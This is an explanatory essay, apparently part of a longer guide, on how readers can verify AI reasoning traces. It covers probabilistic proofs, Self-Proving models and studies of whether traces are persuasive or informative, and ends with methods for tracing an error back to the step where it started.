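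Computer scientists found a way to give formal proofs this property. In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the author rewrites the proof in a special code so that any error in it shows up almost everywhere. Polynomials make this possible. For example, 40 numbers can be encoded by finding the polynomial of degree at most 39 whose value at 1 is the first number, at 2 the second, and so on up to 40, and then listing its values at 1, 2, 3, …, 4,000. Changing one of the original numbers changes the polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 39 can agree in at most 39 places, so at least 3,961 of the 4,000 values will be different.

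The checker also has to detect invalid steps, which spreading out a change doesn't do by itself. The author therefore turns the rules of the proof into equations between polynomials. These equations hold everywhere if every step follows, but fail at most of the points if any step doesn't. The checker tests a few random places to see whether the text is close to the values of a suitable polynomial and whether the equations hold there.

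The main theorem in this area, from 1992, is that any formal proof can be rewritten in a longer, but not hopelessly longer, form that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. A correctly written proof of a true claim always passes, while any text offered as proof of a false claim fails with probability at least 1/2. As with the matrices, 20 repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most about one in a million.

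This method doesn't work on a trace in ordinary prose. Goldreich's *Probabilistic Proof Systems* limits the subject to "mundane and totally formal theorems", such as that a particular map can be coloured with three colours. A proposed colouring proves that theorem if no two neighbouring regions share a colour. There is no such exact rule for deciding whether "it follows by symmetry that" is justified on line 23 of a trace. Encoding the trace's letters as a polynomial would spread a change to the text, but it wouldn't spread a false step, because there would be no equation for the step to violate.

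Someone would first have to translate the trace into a formal language. An ordinary program could then check every line of most proofs, so short checks are more useful for enormous computations. Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) showed that every computation has a short certificate of correctness, although the result relies on either an idealised source of randomness or a new assumption about which problems are hard.

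### Models that prove their answers to a fixed program

A certificate only helps if the model supplies one. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to do this and call them Self-Proving models. Given a question x, the model outputs an answer y. A program called the verifier, V, may then put questions to the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects y. People write V by hand for one kind of problem and prove two things about it:

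- *Completeness*: some honest prover can get V to accept the correct answer to every question.
- *Soundness*: if y is wrong, V accepts it with probability at most s, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has.

Paradise (2026), one of the researchers, contrasts soundness with accuracy in the lecture *Self-Proving Models*. Accuracy is an average over some collection of questions, so a model with 99% accuracy may still be wrong about the question in hand. Soundness holds for each question separately, so if a sound verifier accepts an answer, the user has evidence about that particular answer.

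The idea comes from interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and others introduced in 1985. They cover every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For example, a prover can convince a verifier through questions and answers that a network has no route visiting each point exactly once, even though no short certificate for this is known in general. The prover may need an enormous amount of computation.

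Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a much easier problem, the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers called Bézout coefficients. For 252 and 105, the model should answer 21 and add the coefficients −2 and 5, because

(−2) × 252 + 5 × 105 = 21.

Any number that divides both 252 and 105 also divides the left side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. Since 21 itself divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. The verifier needs only a little arithmetic, asks no questions, and never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0.

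The researchers trained small models with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answer | Correct answer with valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that V accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way of finding the coefficients. The model wrote them out before the proof, and V never saw them. They made a large difference, although the reader doesn't need to check them.

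If V accepts an answer, the answer is correct, but a rejection may only mean that the model failed to prove a correct answer. In the second row of the table, V rejects 39.7% of the answers, although only 1.2% of all the answers are wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers are therefore correct.

In practice, each kind of problem needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. Most related work avoids having to write each verifier by training the verifier too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes such games between a prover and a verifier as mainly a way to train models whose output a weaker verifier can check more easily. A learned verifier can cover problems for which nobody knows how to write one, but it doesn't come with a proof of soundness.

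### Who can rely on a random test

Freivalds' test and the Miller-Rabin test leave a tiny chance of error, and mathematicians don't accept such tests as proofs. The philosopher Don Fallis thinks they have no good reason for this. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) looked for a goal that would explain the refusal. The desire for certainty doesn't explain it, because mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups despite the errors in its proof, and ten or twenty rounds of Miller-Rabin can carry a much smaller risk. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list, Fallis was even inclined to let the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, publish results confirmed in this way.

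Easwaran answers that such evidence isn't transferable, because readers have to trust that the author didn't choose the random numbers to fit. Easwaran considers two ways around this problem and rejects both.

One way to stop an author from choosing test numbers to suit the number n under test is to make everybody use the same list, such as successive digits of π. But if the argument needs only one prime out of a large set, the author can look for a composite n that passes the tests on that list. Cryptographers have a better version of this idea, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which computes the test numbers from the claim itself, so changing the claim changes the list. As *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes, the result then depends on computational hardness. The reader no longer has to trust the author, but does have to assume that nobody has enough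 computing power to try claims until a false one passes by luck.

The other way is to let readers rerun the test with their own random numbers. Easwaran agrees that this gives them good evidence, but says they have repeated an experiment and obtained different data rather than received the author's argument.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, finds this too strict, because readers of an ordinary proof also fill in steps in their own ways. Faced with "since 3/10 < 4/13", one reader cross-multiplies and another compares decimals, and nobody concludes that the proof has failed to transfer. Jackson treats the author's list of random numbers as history, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma differently, and treats the mathematical content as the claim and a method that any competent reader can use to become convinced of it. Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic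 proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, concedes that the earlier argument considered only individuals' goals and that the community's goals matter, but maintains that the goals that transferability serves don't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

A different objection would apply even to readers who run the test themselves. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, describes an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three quarters are black. If someone draws 20 balls, putting each one back, and all are white, then it is overwhelmingly likely that every ball is white. Yet most philosophers would hesitate to say that this person *knows* the next ball won't be black, just as they deny that someone holding a lottery ticket knows it will lose. They would have the same reason to hesitate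 to say that someone who has seen a number pass 20 rounds of Miller-Rabin knows it is prime.

Hamami's objection is about what counts as knowledge and doesn't change the odds. Odds of a million to one are usually enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a matrix product. Easwaran's objection matters more in practice when the trace comes from an AI model, but it is easy to address with Freivalds' test. If the model reports that its product passed 20 random checks, the reader can pick 20 new vectors and run the checks again.

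## How far a trace convinces, and whether it convinces only when right

Many answers come with no certificate and no quick test, so the reader has to judge them by reading the trace. Reading traces may make the reader accept more answers, and it may also make the reader better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Traces that only increase acceptance are persuasive, but they don't help the reader decide which answers to rely on.

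### Why acceptance alone is not enough

Suppose a reader judges 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, under three conditions:

| What the reader sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Answers with persuasive traces | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Answers with informative traces | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |

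The last column is a measure that Palod and colleagues define as

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct).

The persuasive traces raise acceptance from 60 to 80, but half of the accepted answers are still wrong. The informative traces leave acceptance at 60 and reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong to a third. Someone who measured only acceptance would see a large effect from the persuasive traces and none from the informative ones.

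False trust also depends on how often the model is right. A reader who accepts everything has a false trust of 50% here, but would have only 10% with a model that is right nine times out of ten. A reader who accepts a single answer, which happens to be right, has a false trust of zero despite rejecting the other 49 right answers. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are a safer measure.

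In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students labelled a wrong AI response as correct in 68% of their judgements on seven questions about digital circuits. The researchers attribute this to the AI's plausible explanations. They may be right, but to show it they would need to compare these students with others who saw the same answers without explanations.

### An experiment with five conditions

Palod and colleagues made that comparison. They took problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a fixed fee. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the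 others also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
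| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

These results are milder than the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. In the table, people who saw the raw trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

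The researchers also conclude that only the two-sided argument improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between how often readers accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was almost the same for the two-sided argument as for the raw trace. Readers of the two-sided argument accepted fewer answers of both kinds, which is an advantage when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

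The study is also small. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points, so a difference of less than 14 points could easily be chance. The rise from 60.4% to 75.0% is just above that threshold, and the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is below it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person contributed four judgements to each rate and a trusting person will tend to accept all four.

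After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found the raw trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they did not, they accepted about 53% and 22%. These figures are calculated from the published percentages. Some participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion. Still, participants' sense that they understood the trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

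A larger experiment found the same kind of persuasion. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but did not noticeably change their accuracy. However, these explanations only weighed up a person's characteristics and contained no chain of steps to check, so they offered a reader less than a mathematical trace does.

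AI judges show the effect too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations made most of 14 AI judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear average change in how well the judges told the two apart. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly shifted.

### Scoring a justification by the errors it exposes

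Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, designed a score, which they call balanced verifiability, to measure whether justifications help readers judge answers. It takes four steps:

1. A rater sees a question and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right.
2. A rater sees the justification as well, and judges again.
3. The researchers sort the responses into four cells, by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict was correct.
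4. They work out the share of correct second verdicts in each cell and take the plain average of the four shares.

In symbols,

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

The first two cells contain wrong answers that the first verdict accepted (false positives, FP) or rejected (true negatives, TN). The other two contain right answers that it rejected (false negatives, FN) or accepted (true positives, TP). A perfect score, averaged over the four cells, is 1. A rater who accepts everything scores 1 in the two cells with right answers and 0 in the others, so the average is 0.5 however accurate the model is.

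The researchers tested people as well as AI raters. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test judged answers to 40 competition problems, with about three minutes per answer and no scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With 152 judgements of each kind, a gap of 2.7 points could easily be chance. The justifications probably made little difference because the students could judge most of the answers without them. The high-school graduates in the experiment by Palod and colleagues had much more to gain.

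For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as raters. They compared seven models on five collections of questions, and the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. Two models on GSM8K, the collection of school word problems, show where the loss occurs:

| Share of second verdicts that were correct | Llama 3.1 8B (77.9% accurate) | DeepSeek-V3 (95.9% accurate) |
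|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, accepted at first | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| Wrong answers, rejected at first | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| Right answers, rejected at first | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| Right answers, accepted at first | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.804 | 0.569 |

The acceptance rate in the second row is especially high for DeepSeek-V3. The raters had correctly rejected these answers, but they accepted almost three quarters of them after seeing the justification. Stronger models may well argue better for their mistakes, but this result is weak evidence that they do. Each model answered only 200 questions from the collection, so DeepSeek-V3 made about eight mistakes, which the researchers then divided between two cells. Those mistakes are also likely to be on the hardest questions or on ones where the answer key is doubtful, while the weaker model's mistakes include many simple slips.

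The raters also reached the two verdicts differently. They could write out some reasoning before judging an answer alone, but had to reply yes or no immediately when they saw the justification. A worse second verdict may therefore come partly from being unable to write out reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues chose these settings because they best matched the students' judgements. The trend also has exceptions. On the competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick was 90.3% accurate and had the highest score of all seven models.

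The attempts to improve the score are more useful to a reader. Rewriting a justification as numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler words lowered the score on GSM8K for all three models tested. Making the least confident responses sound uncertain worked no better than making every response sound uncertain, because the models often didn't know when they were wrong. Two other methods did help:

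- *Reflect-and-rephrase*, for mathematics. A model compares the response with several other responses to the same question, looks for places where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083.
- *Oracle-rephrase*, for factual questions. A model lists the claims in the justification, a stronger model checks each one, and the first model adds a note beside every claim that failed or that the stronger model couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

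Both methods add information that the original justification lacked. But both need other responses to the problem, so a machine has to solve it again even though the reader doesn't. Oracle-rephrase also makes readers depend on the stronger model, because they are partly reading that model's verdicts.

### Confident tone, agreement and missing steps

A reader can also miss an error because of how the trace presents it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description, along with an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour shown was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound reasoning and inserted one of three flaws into most of the examples. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the model's verdict from 1 to 7.

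| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw inserted | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to find a missing step they have to work out what the argument needed. This is a problem in practice because omissions were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. But an omission isn't always an error, and some participants may have noticed the gap and considered the missing step too obvious to need stating.

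The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" for a hedged version and "clearly" for a confident one. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged examples, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement hardly changed. These averages seem to include the examples with no flaw, because they are close to the average of all four rows in the table (about 48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (about 58%). If so, part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, so the figures don't show how much confident wording reduces a reader's ability to tell sound reasoning from flawed. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording does some harm.

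Readers who agreed with a verdict were less likely to have reported an error (the correlation was −0.29). Finding an error may have lowered their agreement, since participants rated their agreement after looking for errors and nobody recorded their opinions before they read the reasoning. Park and colleagues don't claim that agreeing with a verdict made people check less. They do show that people who missed an error agreed with the verdict almost as much (4.08) as people who had read sound reasoning, so an undetected flaw barely reduced their reliance on the model.

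### Why a long argument can be convincing at all

If readers miss errors even in short passages, it is puzzling that anyone trusts a long argument. Suppose each step is right with probability 99%, given that the earlier ones are. The probability that all 100 steps of an argument are right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So an argument of that length is more likely than not to contain an error, even though each step is very reliable. The worry goes back to David Hume, and researchers now apply it to language models. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the same product for questions that require a model to link several facts. In *Law And Order* (2026), which covers tax calculations, errors were concentrated in the longer chains, as expected from the product.

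The product is often misapplied, however. It gives the probability that every step is right, which is lower than the probability that the conclusion is true. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, explains the difference with a car mechanic. Suppose you are 80% sure that the mechanic is 90% reliable, and the mechanic tells you that you need a new battery. Multiplying the two gives 72%. But if you are wrong about the mechanic, you may still need a battery, and with nothing else to go on the chance of that is 50%. The probability that you need one is therefore

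0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

The friends trace from the start also fails at its last step, though two people do have the same number of friends. Roush's correction is reassuring to a reader who only wants the conclusion, but the argument is sound only if every step holds, so the 37% still applies to a reader checking soundness.

Roush also explains why spelling out an argument can make it more reliable, even though it adds steps. Replacing a single leap that is 90% reliable with five small steps that are each 99% reliable raises the reliability of that part of the argument to 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The benefit may disappear if the small steps are tedious and readers lose concentration.

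Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, offer a different answer to the puzzle. They argue that the claims in a proof form a network and support one another in two ways. First, a claim may have several lines of argument behind it. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, a chain of 100 steps contains an error with probability 63%. If two independent chains of 50 steps lead to the same claim, the probability that both contain an error is only (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)², or about 16%. Second, support can run from a conclusion back to its premises. A doubtful lemma becomes more credible if it leads to results that the reader already believes.

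To see what this does to belief, they simulated a reader who keeps changing their mind about each claim in a proof under the influence of the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. A number β sets how strongly connected claims influence each other, and corresponds to an error rate per link of

ε = 1 / (1 + e^(2β)).

They ran this on the networks of 48 proofs written for the proof checker Coq and four texts by people, including Euclid's *Geometry*. As ε fell, the simulated reader's confidence jumped at some point to near certainty instead of rising gradually, which can't happen with a simple chain of steps. With a 1% error rate per link, the reader ended up more than 99% sure of the theorem in most of the Coq proofs.

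Viteri and DeDeo point out that a theorem with a logical error could spread conviction through its network just as "explosively" as a valid one. They had no collection of invalid proofs to compare, so they could not test whether invalid proofs lack the structure that produces the jump. The model therefore explains how people come to accept proofs, but not how they tell sound arguments from unsound ones. It also implies a risk for readers who already know the answer. If support from the conclusion becomes too strong compared with support from the steps, belief in the proof depends entirely on belief in the conclusion.

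When different lines of argument in a long AI trace agree, that is weaker evidence that the trace is right than agreement between independent arguments would be, because a second derivation builds on the text of the first and can easily inherit its mistakes. If a model misreads 10% of questions, further derivations from the same reading won't bring the risk of error below 10%.

Experiments suggest that early mistakes persist. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a trace strongly influences the final answer, and that people tend to overestimate how well models correct themselves. *Re²* (2026) cut off wrong responses partway and had the model continue from there. For most of these responses, continuing from just the first 20% made the model do significantly worse than starting over.

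The same researchers collected 128 responses to each problem and found that the longer ones were less often right. Since they compared responses to the same problem, difficulty can't explain this. A likelier reason is that a model writes more when it is stuck. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), failed traces averaged 1.03 episodes of going back and forth between unstable or mistaken ideas without making progress, compared with 0.2 in successful ones. So a reader shouldn't take the length of a raw trace as a sign of care. None of this applies to a write-up, which may be long because the proof is long, and which can contain independent lines of argument if its author puts them there.

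### How to read a trace without being talked into it

A habit worth trying is to write down a verdict on the answer before reading the argument, even if the verdict is only a guess. The students tested by Zhu and colleagues did not do measurably worse when they judged without a justification. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the answer had to give their own before seeing the model's, and those who then saw no explanation judged the model correctly 80% of the time. That group was small and may have known more, and neither study tested the habit itself. But it takes little time, and if the trace then changes your mind, you can look for the step that changed it and check that step first.

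Asking for the case against an answer as well as the case for it is useful because a good objection gives the reader something to check. The evidence that asking for both lowers acceptance of wrong answers is weak, as the sampling error shows. In one of the problems that Palod and colleagues used, the correct answer was π²/4 − 2. The case against it was that the answer would be π²/4 + 2 if the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2 were −1 instead of 1. Anyone who remembers that x and sin x are both positive on that interval can dismiss this objection without doing the integral. Objections such as "the symmetry property might be misapplied" are much less useful, so it is reasonable to ask the model to name a particular line and what would go wrong there.

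People are worst at noticing missing steps, so it helps to look for them deliberately. At every "therefore", a reader can check which earlier lines the conclusion needs and whether they are enough. In the friends trace, that means asking why n people can't have n different numbers of friends. If the answer isn't obvious, the reader can have the model fill in the gap and check the new steps in place of the old one.

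Confident wording and an attractive layout are not good reasons to trust a trace. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found that people preferred traces organised into plans and subproblems, but plain step-by-step traces were better for finding errors. Asking the model to sound less certain doesn't solve this, because it will hedge its correct steps too.

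When the answer matters, a reader can get a second solution in a new conversation, where the model can't build on its first attempt, and compare the two. A disagreement shows where to look, which is the idea behind reflect-and-rephrase. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially if both solutions come from the same model, because the model may misread the question the same way twice.

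## Finding the step where a trace goes wrong

When two solutions disagree, or an answer fails a quick test, the reader knows there is an error but not where it is. Checking every line from the top is slow for a trace of a hundred steps, and the reader has to remember all the earlier lines to judge each new one. It is usually less work to identify the claims the conclusion depends on and check only those.

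### Tracing back from the conclusion

The procedure has four parts:

1. Split the trace into single claims. "So x = 17, which makes the triangle right-angled" contains two claims and needs two checks. Leave out lines that claim nothing, such as "let me try another approach".
2. For each claim, list what it uses. This may include earlier claims, facts from the question, and outside facts such as a theorem.
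3. Start at the conclusion and follow the lists backwards, marking every claim you reach.
4. Check each marked claim against its own list and ignore the rest of the trace.

For the trace about friends, the lists are short:

| Claim | What it uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Each person has between 0 and n − 1 friends in the group | The question |
| 2. There are n possible values | Claim 1 |
| 3. There are n people | The question |
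| 4. Two people share a value | Claims 2 and 3, and the pigeonhole principle |

The conclusion depends on all four claims, so each needs checking. Claim 1 holds because nobody counts as their own friend. Claim 2 holds because there are n whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and claim 3 comes straight from the question. Claim 4 fails when checked against only its premises, because they would allow one of two people to have the value 0 and the other 1.

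Two real people could not have 0 friends and 1 friend, because friendship is mutual. A reader with the whole story in mind may supply that fact without noticing and accept the step. The lists also show that no claim uses mutual friendship, although the question mentions it. An unused condition is a good place to look for a missing step, though some questions include more than the solution needs.

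A proof that √2 is irrational may begin "suppose √2 = a/b". The false claims that follow from this assumption are not errors, because the proof needs them to reach a contradiction. Any assumption a claim depends on belongs on that claim's list of dependencies, and the claim is provisional until the trace establishes or drops the assumption.

The third part of the procedure can remove most of the text in a long raw trace. The reader skips little of a concise write-up because nearly every claim leads to the conclusion, but each check still involves only a few lines.

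### Checking each step on its premises alone

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had AI models carry out much the same procedure. A premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC, is a trace in which every step comes with a list of its premises. For a step sᵢ, the premises are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

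- *Verifiability*: Pᵢ is enough to check whether sᵢ is correct.
- *Minimality*: without any one of the steps in Pᵢ, that check is no longer possible.

A model first reads the trace up to each step and identifies the step's premises. It then checks the step itself for a mathematical error, and checks whether the step logically conflicts with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and their premises to find *accumulation errors*, which are steps that are correct in themselves but rest on a wrong premise. For example, if one step calculates 7 × 8 as 54 and the next adds 6 to get 60, the second step is an accumulation error because its addition is correct but the 54 is wrong.

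Listing too many premises is better than listing too few, because a sound step may look unfounded if a necessary premise is missing, while an extra one only adds a little reading. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, found at least 96% of the premises in each of four collections of maths problems, though 19% to 30% of the steps it named were not premises. Asking about each pair of steps separately worked less well, because the models tended to include indirect premises, such as the premise of a premise. It also takes 780 questions for a trace of 40 steps, instead of about 40.

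According to Mukherjee and colleagues, checking steps on their premises alone made models 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at classifying them. The gain wasn't universal: Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model they tested, fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on competition problems. The results for Llama 3.1 70B on school word problems that it had to judge from wrong solutions show where the improvement came from:

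| Kind of step | Classified correctly with the whole trace so far | Classified correctly with premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% |
| Wrong in itself | 60.9% | 75.3% |
| Sound, but resting on an earlier error | 12.0% | 57.5% |

With PARC, the model caught more of the real errors than it did with the whole trace, but it also misjudged 11% of the correct steps, instead of 3%. The largest gain was on accumulation errors, which are steps that depend on an earlier mistake. Some of that gain came from PARC using a program to identify these steps from the links, whereas the model had to identify them itself when given the whole trace.

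The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. When the researchers inspected 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with its error labels in five. They also compared the models' natural errors with errors that GPT-4o had planted in correct solutions. On school problems, GPT-4o with premises classified 86.7% of steps correctly in traces with planted errors but only 65.2% in those with natural ones. A checker's score on planted errors is therefore likely to overstate its accuracy on natural ones.

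### Most wrong steps in a raw trace are never used

A reader who finds an error may be tempted to reject the answer at once. In a raw trace that is usually premature, as Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, found by mapping which steps depend on which. They used 1,260 traces from five models, with almost 248,000 steps in total, on competition maths, science questions and debating topics. For the maths and science traces, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each reasoning step was valid. In the traces from the three models trained to reason at length (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120B), the wrong steps divided as follows:

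| What became of the wrong step | Share of wrong steps |
|---|---|
| The final answer did not depend on it | 79.6% |
| The final answer depended on it and was wrong | 14.4% |
| The final answer depended on it and was right | 6.0% |

A reviewer who finds an error should follow the links forward to see whether the conclusion depends on it. If it doesn't, the error can be set aside. If it does, the argument as written is unsound and the answer is in serious doubt. Among wrong steps that the final answer depended on, about 70% came with a wrong answer. The other 30% or so came with a right answer, but they still matter to anyone who needs a sound argument.

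In one trace, a model works out the mass of a chemical group, OCH₂CH₃, as "16 + 13 = 31?", then stops and corrects it to 16 + 29 = 45. The first sum uses a wrong number and adds it incorrectly, but nothing later depends on it. Models check their work partway through like this about 19 times per trace, and check a finished answer about 6 times. This midway checking helps, but not reliably. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was valid 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time, so models sometimes "corrected" steps that were already right.

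The model's comments on its own work can help a reader decide where to start. Steps followed by approval ("looks good") were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps followed by uncertainty and 45.6% for steps followed by disapproval. It makes sense to check the steps with uncertain or disapproving comments first, though almost half of those with disapproving comments were correct.

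The 79.6% figure is somewhat uncertain. It is a share of errors, not of traces, so a few traces with many abandoned attempts can raise it substantially. A model also drew the links, which had an F1 score of 0.646 when compared with links drawn by people. F1 combines missed and spurious links, and 1 is perfect. On another 30 traces that the researchers corrected by hand, the score was 0.869. Each missed link can make an error look unused when the answer did depend on it. The figure also applies only to raw traces. An error in a write-up is much more likely to matter because a write-up has no abandoned attempts.

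The links also describe the written argument, not the process that produced it. Lee and colleagues hid single steps from QwQ-32B and measured how much its predictions of later steps changed. Using those changes to predict the links in the text worked hardly better than assuming each step depends on the ones just before it.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

Even when an error does affect the answer, the first thing that looks wrong may not be the mistake. Suppose a coat costs 96 euros after a 20% discount, and a model works out the original price:

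1. The discount is 20% of 96, which is 19.20.
2. The original price is 96 + 19.20 = 115.20.
3. To check, 20% of 115.20 is 23.04.
4. That makes the sale price 115.20 − 23.04 = 92.16, which is not 96.

The mistake is in step 1, which takes 20% of the sale price instead of the original price. It is easy to miss because 20% of 96 is 19.20, and every other calculation in the trace is also correct. The problem first shows in step 4, which is itself correct. The reader can trace it back through steps 3 and 2 to step 1, then compare the claim there with the question. Replacing step 1 with "96 is 80% of the original price" gives an original price of 120 euros, and 20% off 120 is 96.

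People who label failures in the logs of coding agents use the same backward search. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators start from the output of a failed test, find the step that produced it, and ask what earlier decision led to that step. They keep working backward until the preceding steps contain no error or are unrelated to the failure.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, automated this search in a method called Progression-aware Reasoning Origin, or PRO. An AI model does the checking, in four stages:

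1. It checks each step in two directions: whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and whether the next step can build on it.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits the two neighbouring steps into smaller pieces and looks again.
3. The first step that still fails is where the error shows. The model then draws up a list of at most five steps where the error may have started, including this one.
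4. It rewrites each step on the list and tests whether the new version fits the steps around it. With these results in hand, it chooses the likeliest origin.

The rewriting test isn't conclusive, because a correct repair may not fit the next line. In the coat trace, a corrected step 1 leads to 120 euros, but the old step 2 still adds 19.20. PRO uses the test only as one piece of evidence when it ranks the candidates.

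Wang and colleagues compared PRO with several alternatives, including a forward-only method that evaluates each part of a trace based on what came before it. They used 400 traces on school word problems, in which people had marked the first error, and 450 medical traces, half with planted errors. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of flawed traces in which the method identified the first wrong step, and the second is the share of correct traces that it marked as correct.

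| Model doing the checking | School problems, forward-only | School problems, PRO | Medical, forward-only | Medical, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% / 94.8% | 68.1% / 94.3% | 27.6% / 81.8% | 40.0% / 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% / 97.4% | 76.8% / 90.7% | 28.9% / 80.4% | 38.2% / 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% / 95.3% | 80.7% / 95.3% | 33.8% / 59.1% | 42.2% / 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% / 93.3% | 70.5% / 92.8% | 12.4% / 88.4% | 27.1% / 86.7% |

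PRO made little difference on school problems. It clearly helped only Qwen2.5-72B, which also flagged more sound traces as flawed. On medical traces, PRO found the origin of the error 8 to 15 points more often, but it also raised more false alarms and still missed the origin in more than half of the flawed traces. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was simply shown the whole trace, it found the origin slightly more often than with PRO (44.9%), but it accepted only a third of the sound traces.

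The best evidence for looking in both directions comes from an arithmetic task whose size the researchers could vary. At the smallest size, PRO scored 98.4% and the forward-only method scored 99.4%. At the largest, PRO scored 56.5% and the forward-only method 46.6%. Both methods got much worse, but the results fit the idea that PRO helps more when an error can spread through more steps.

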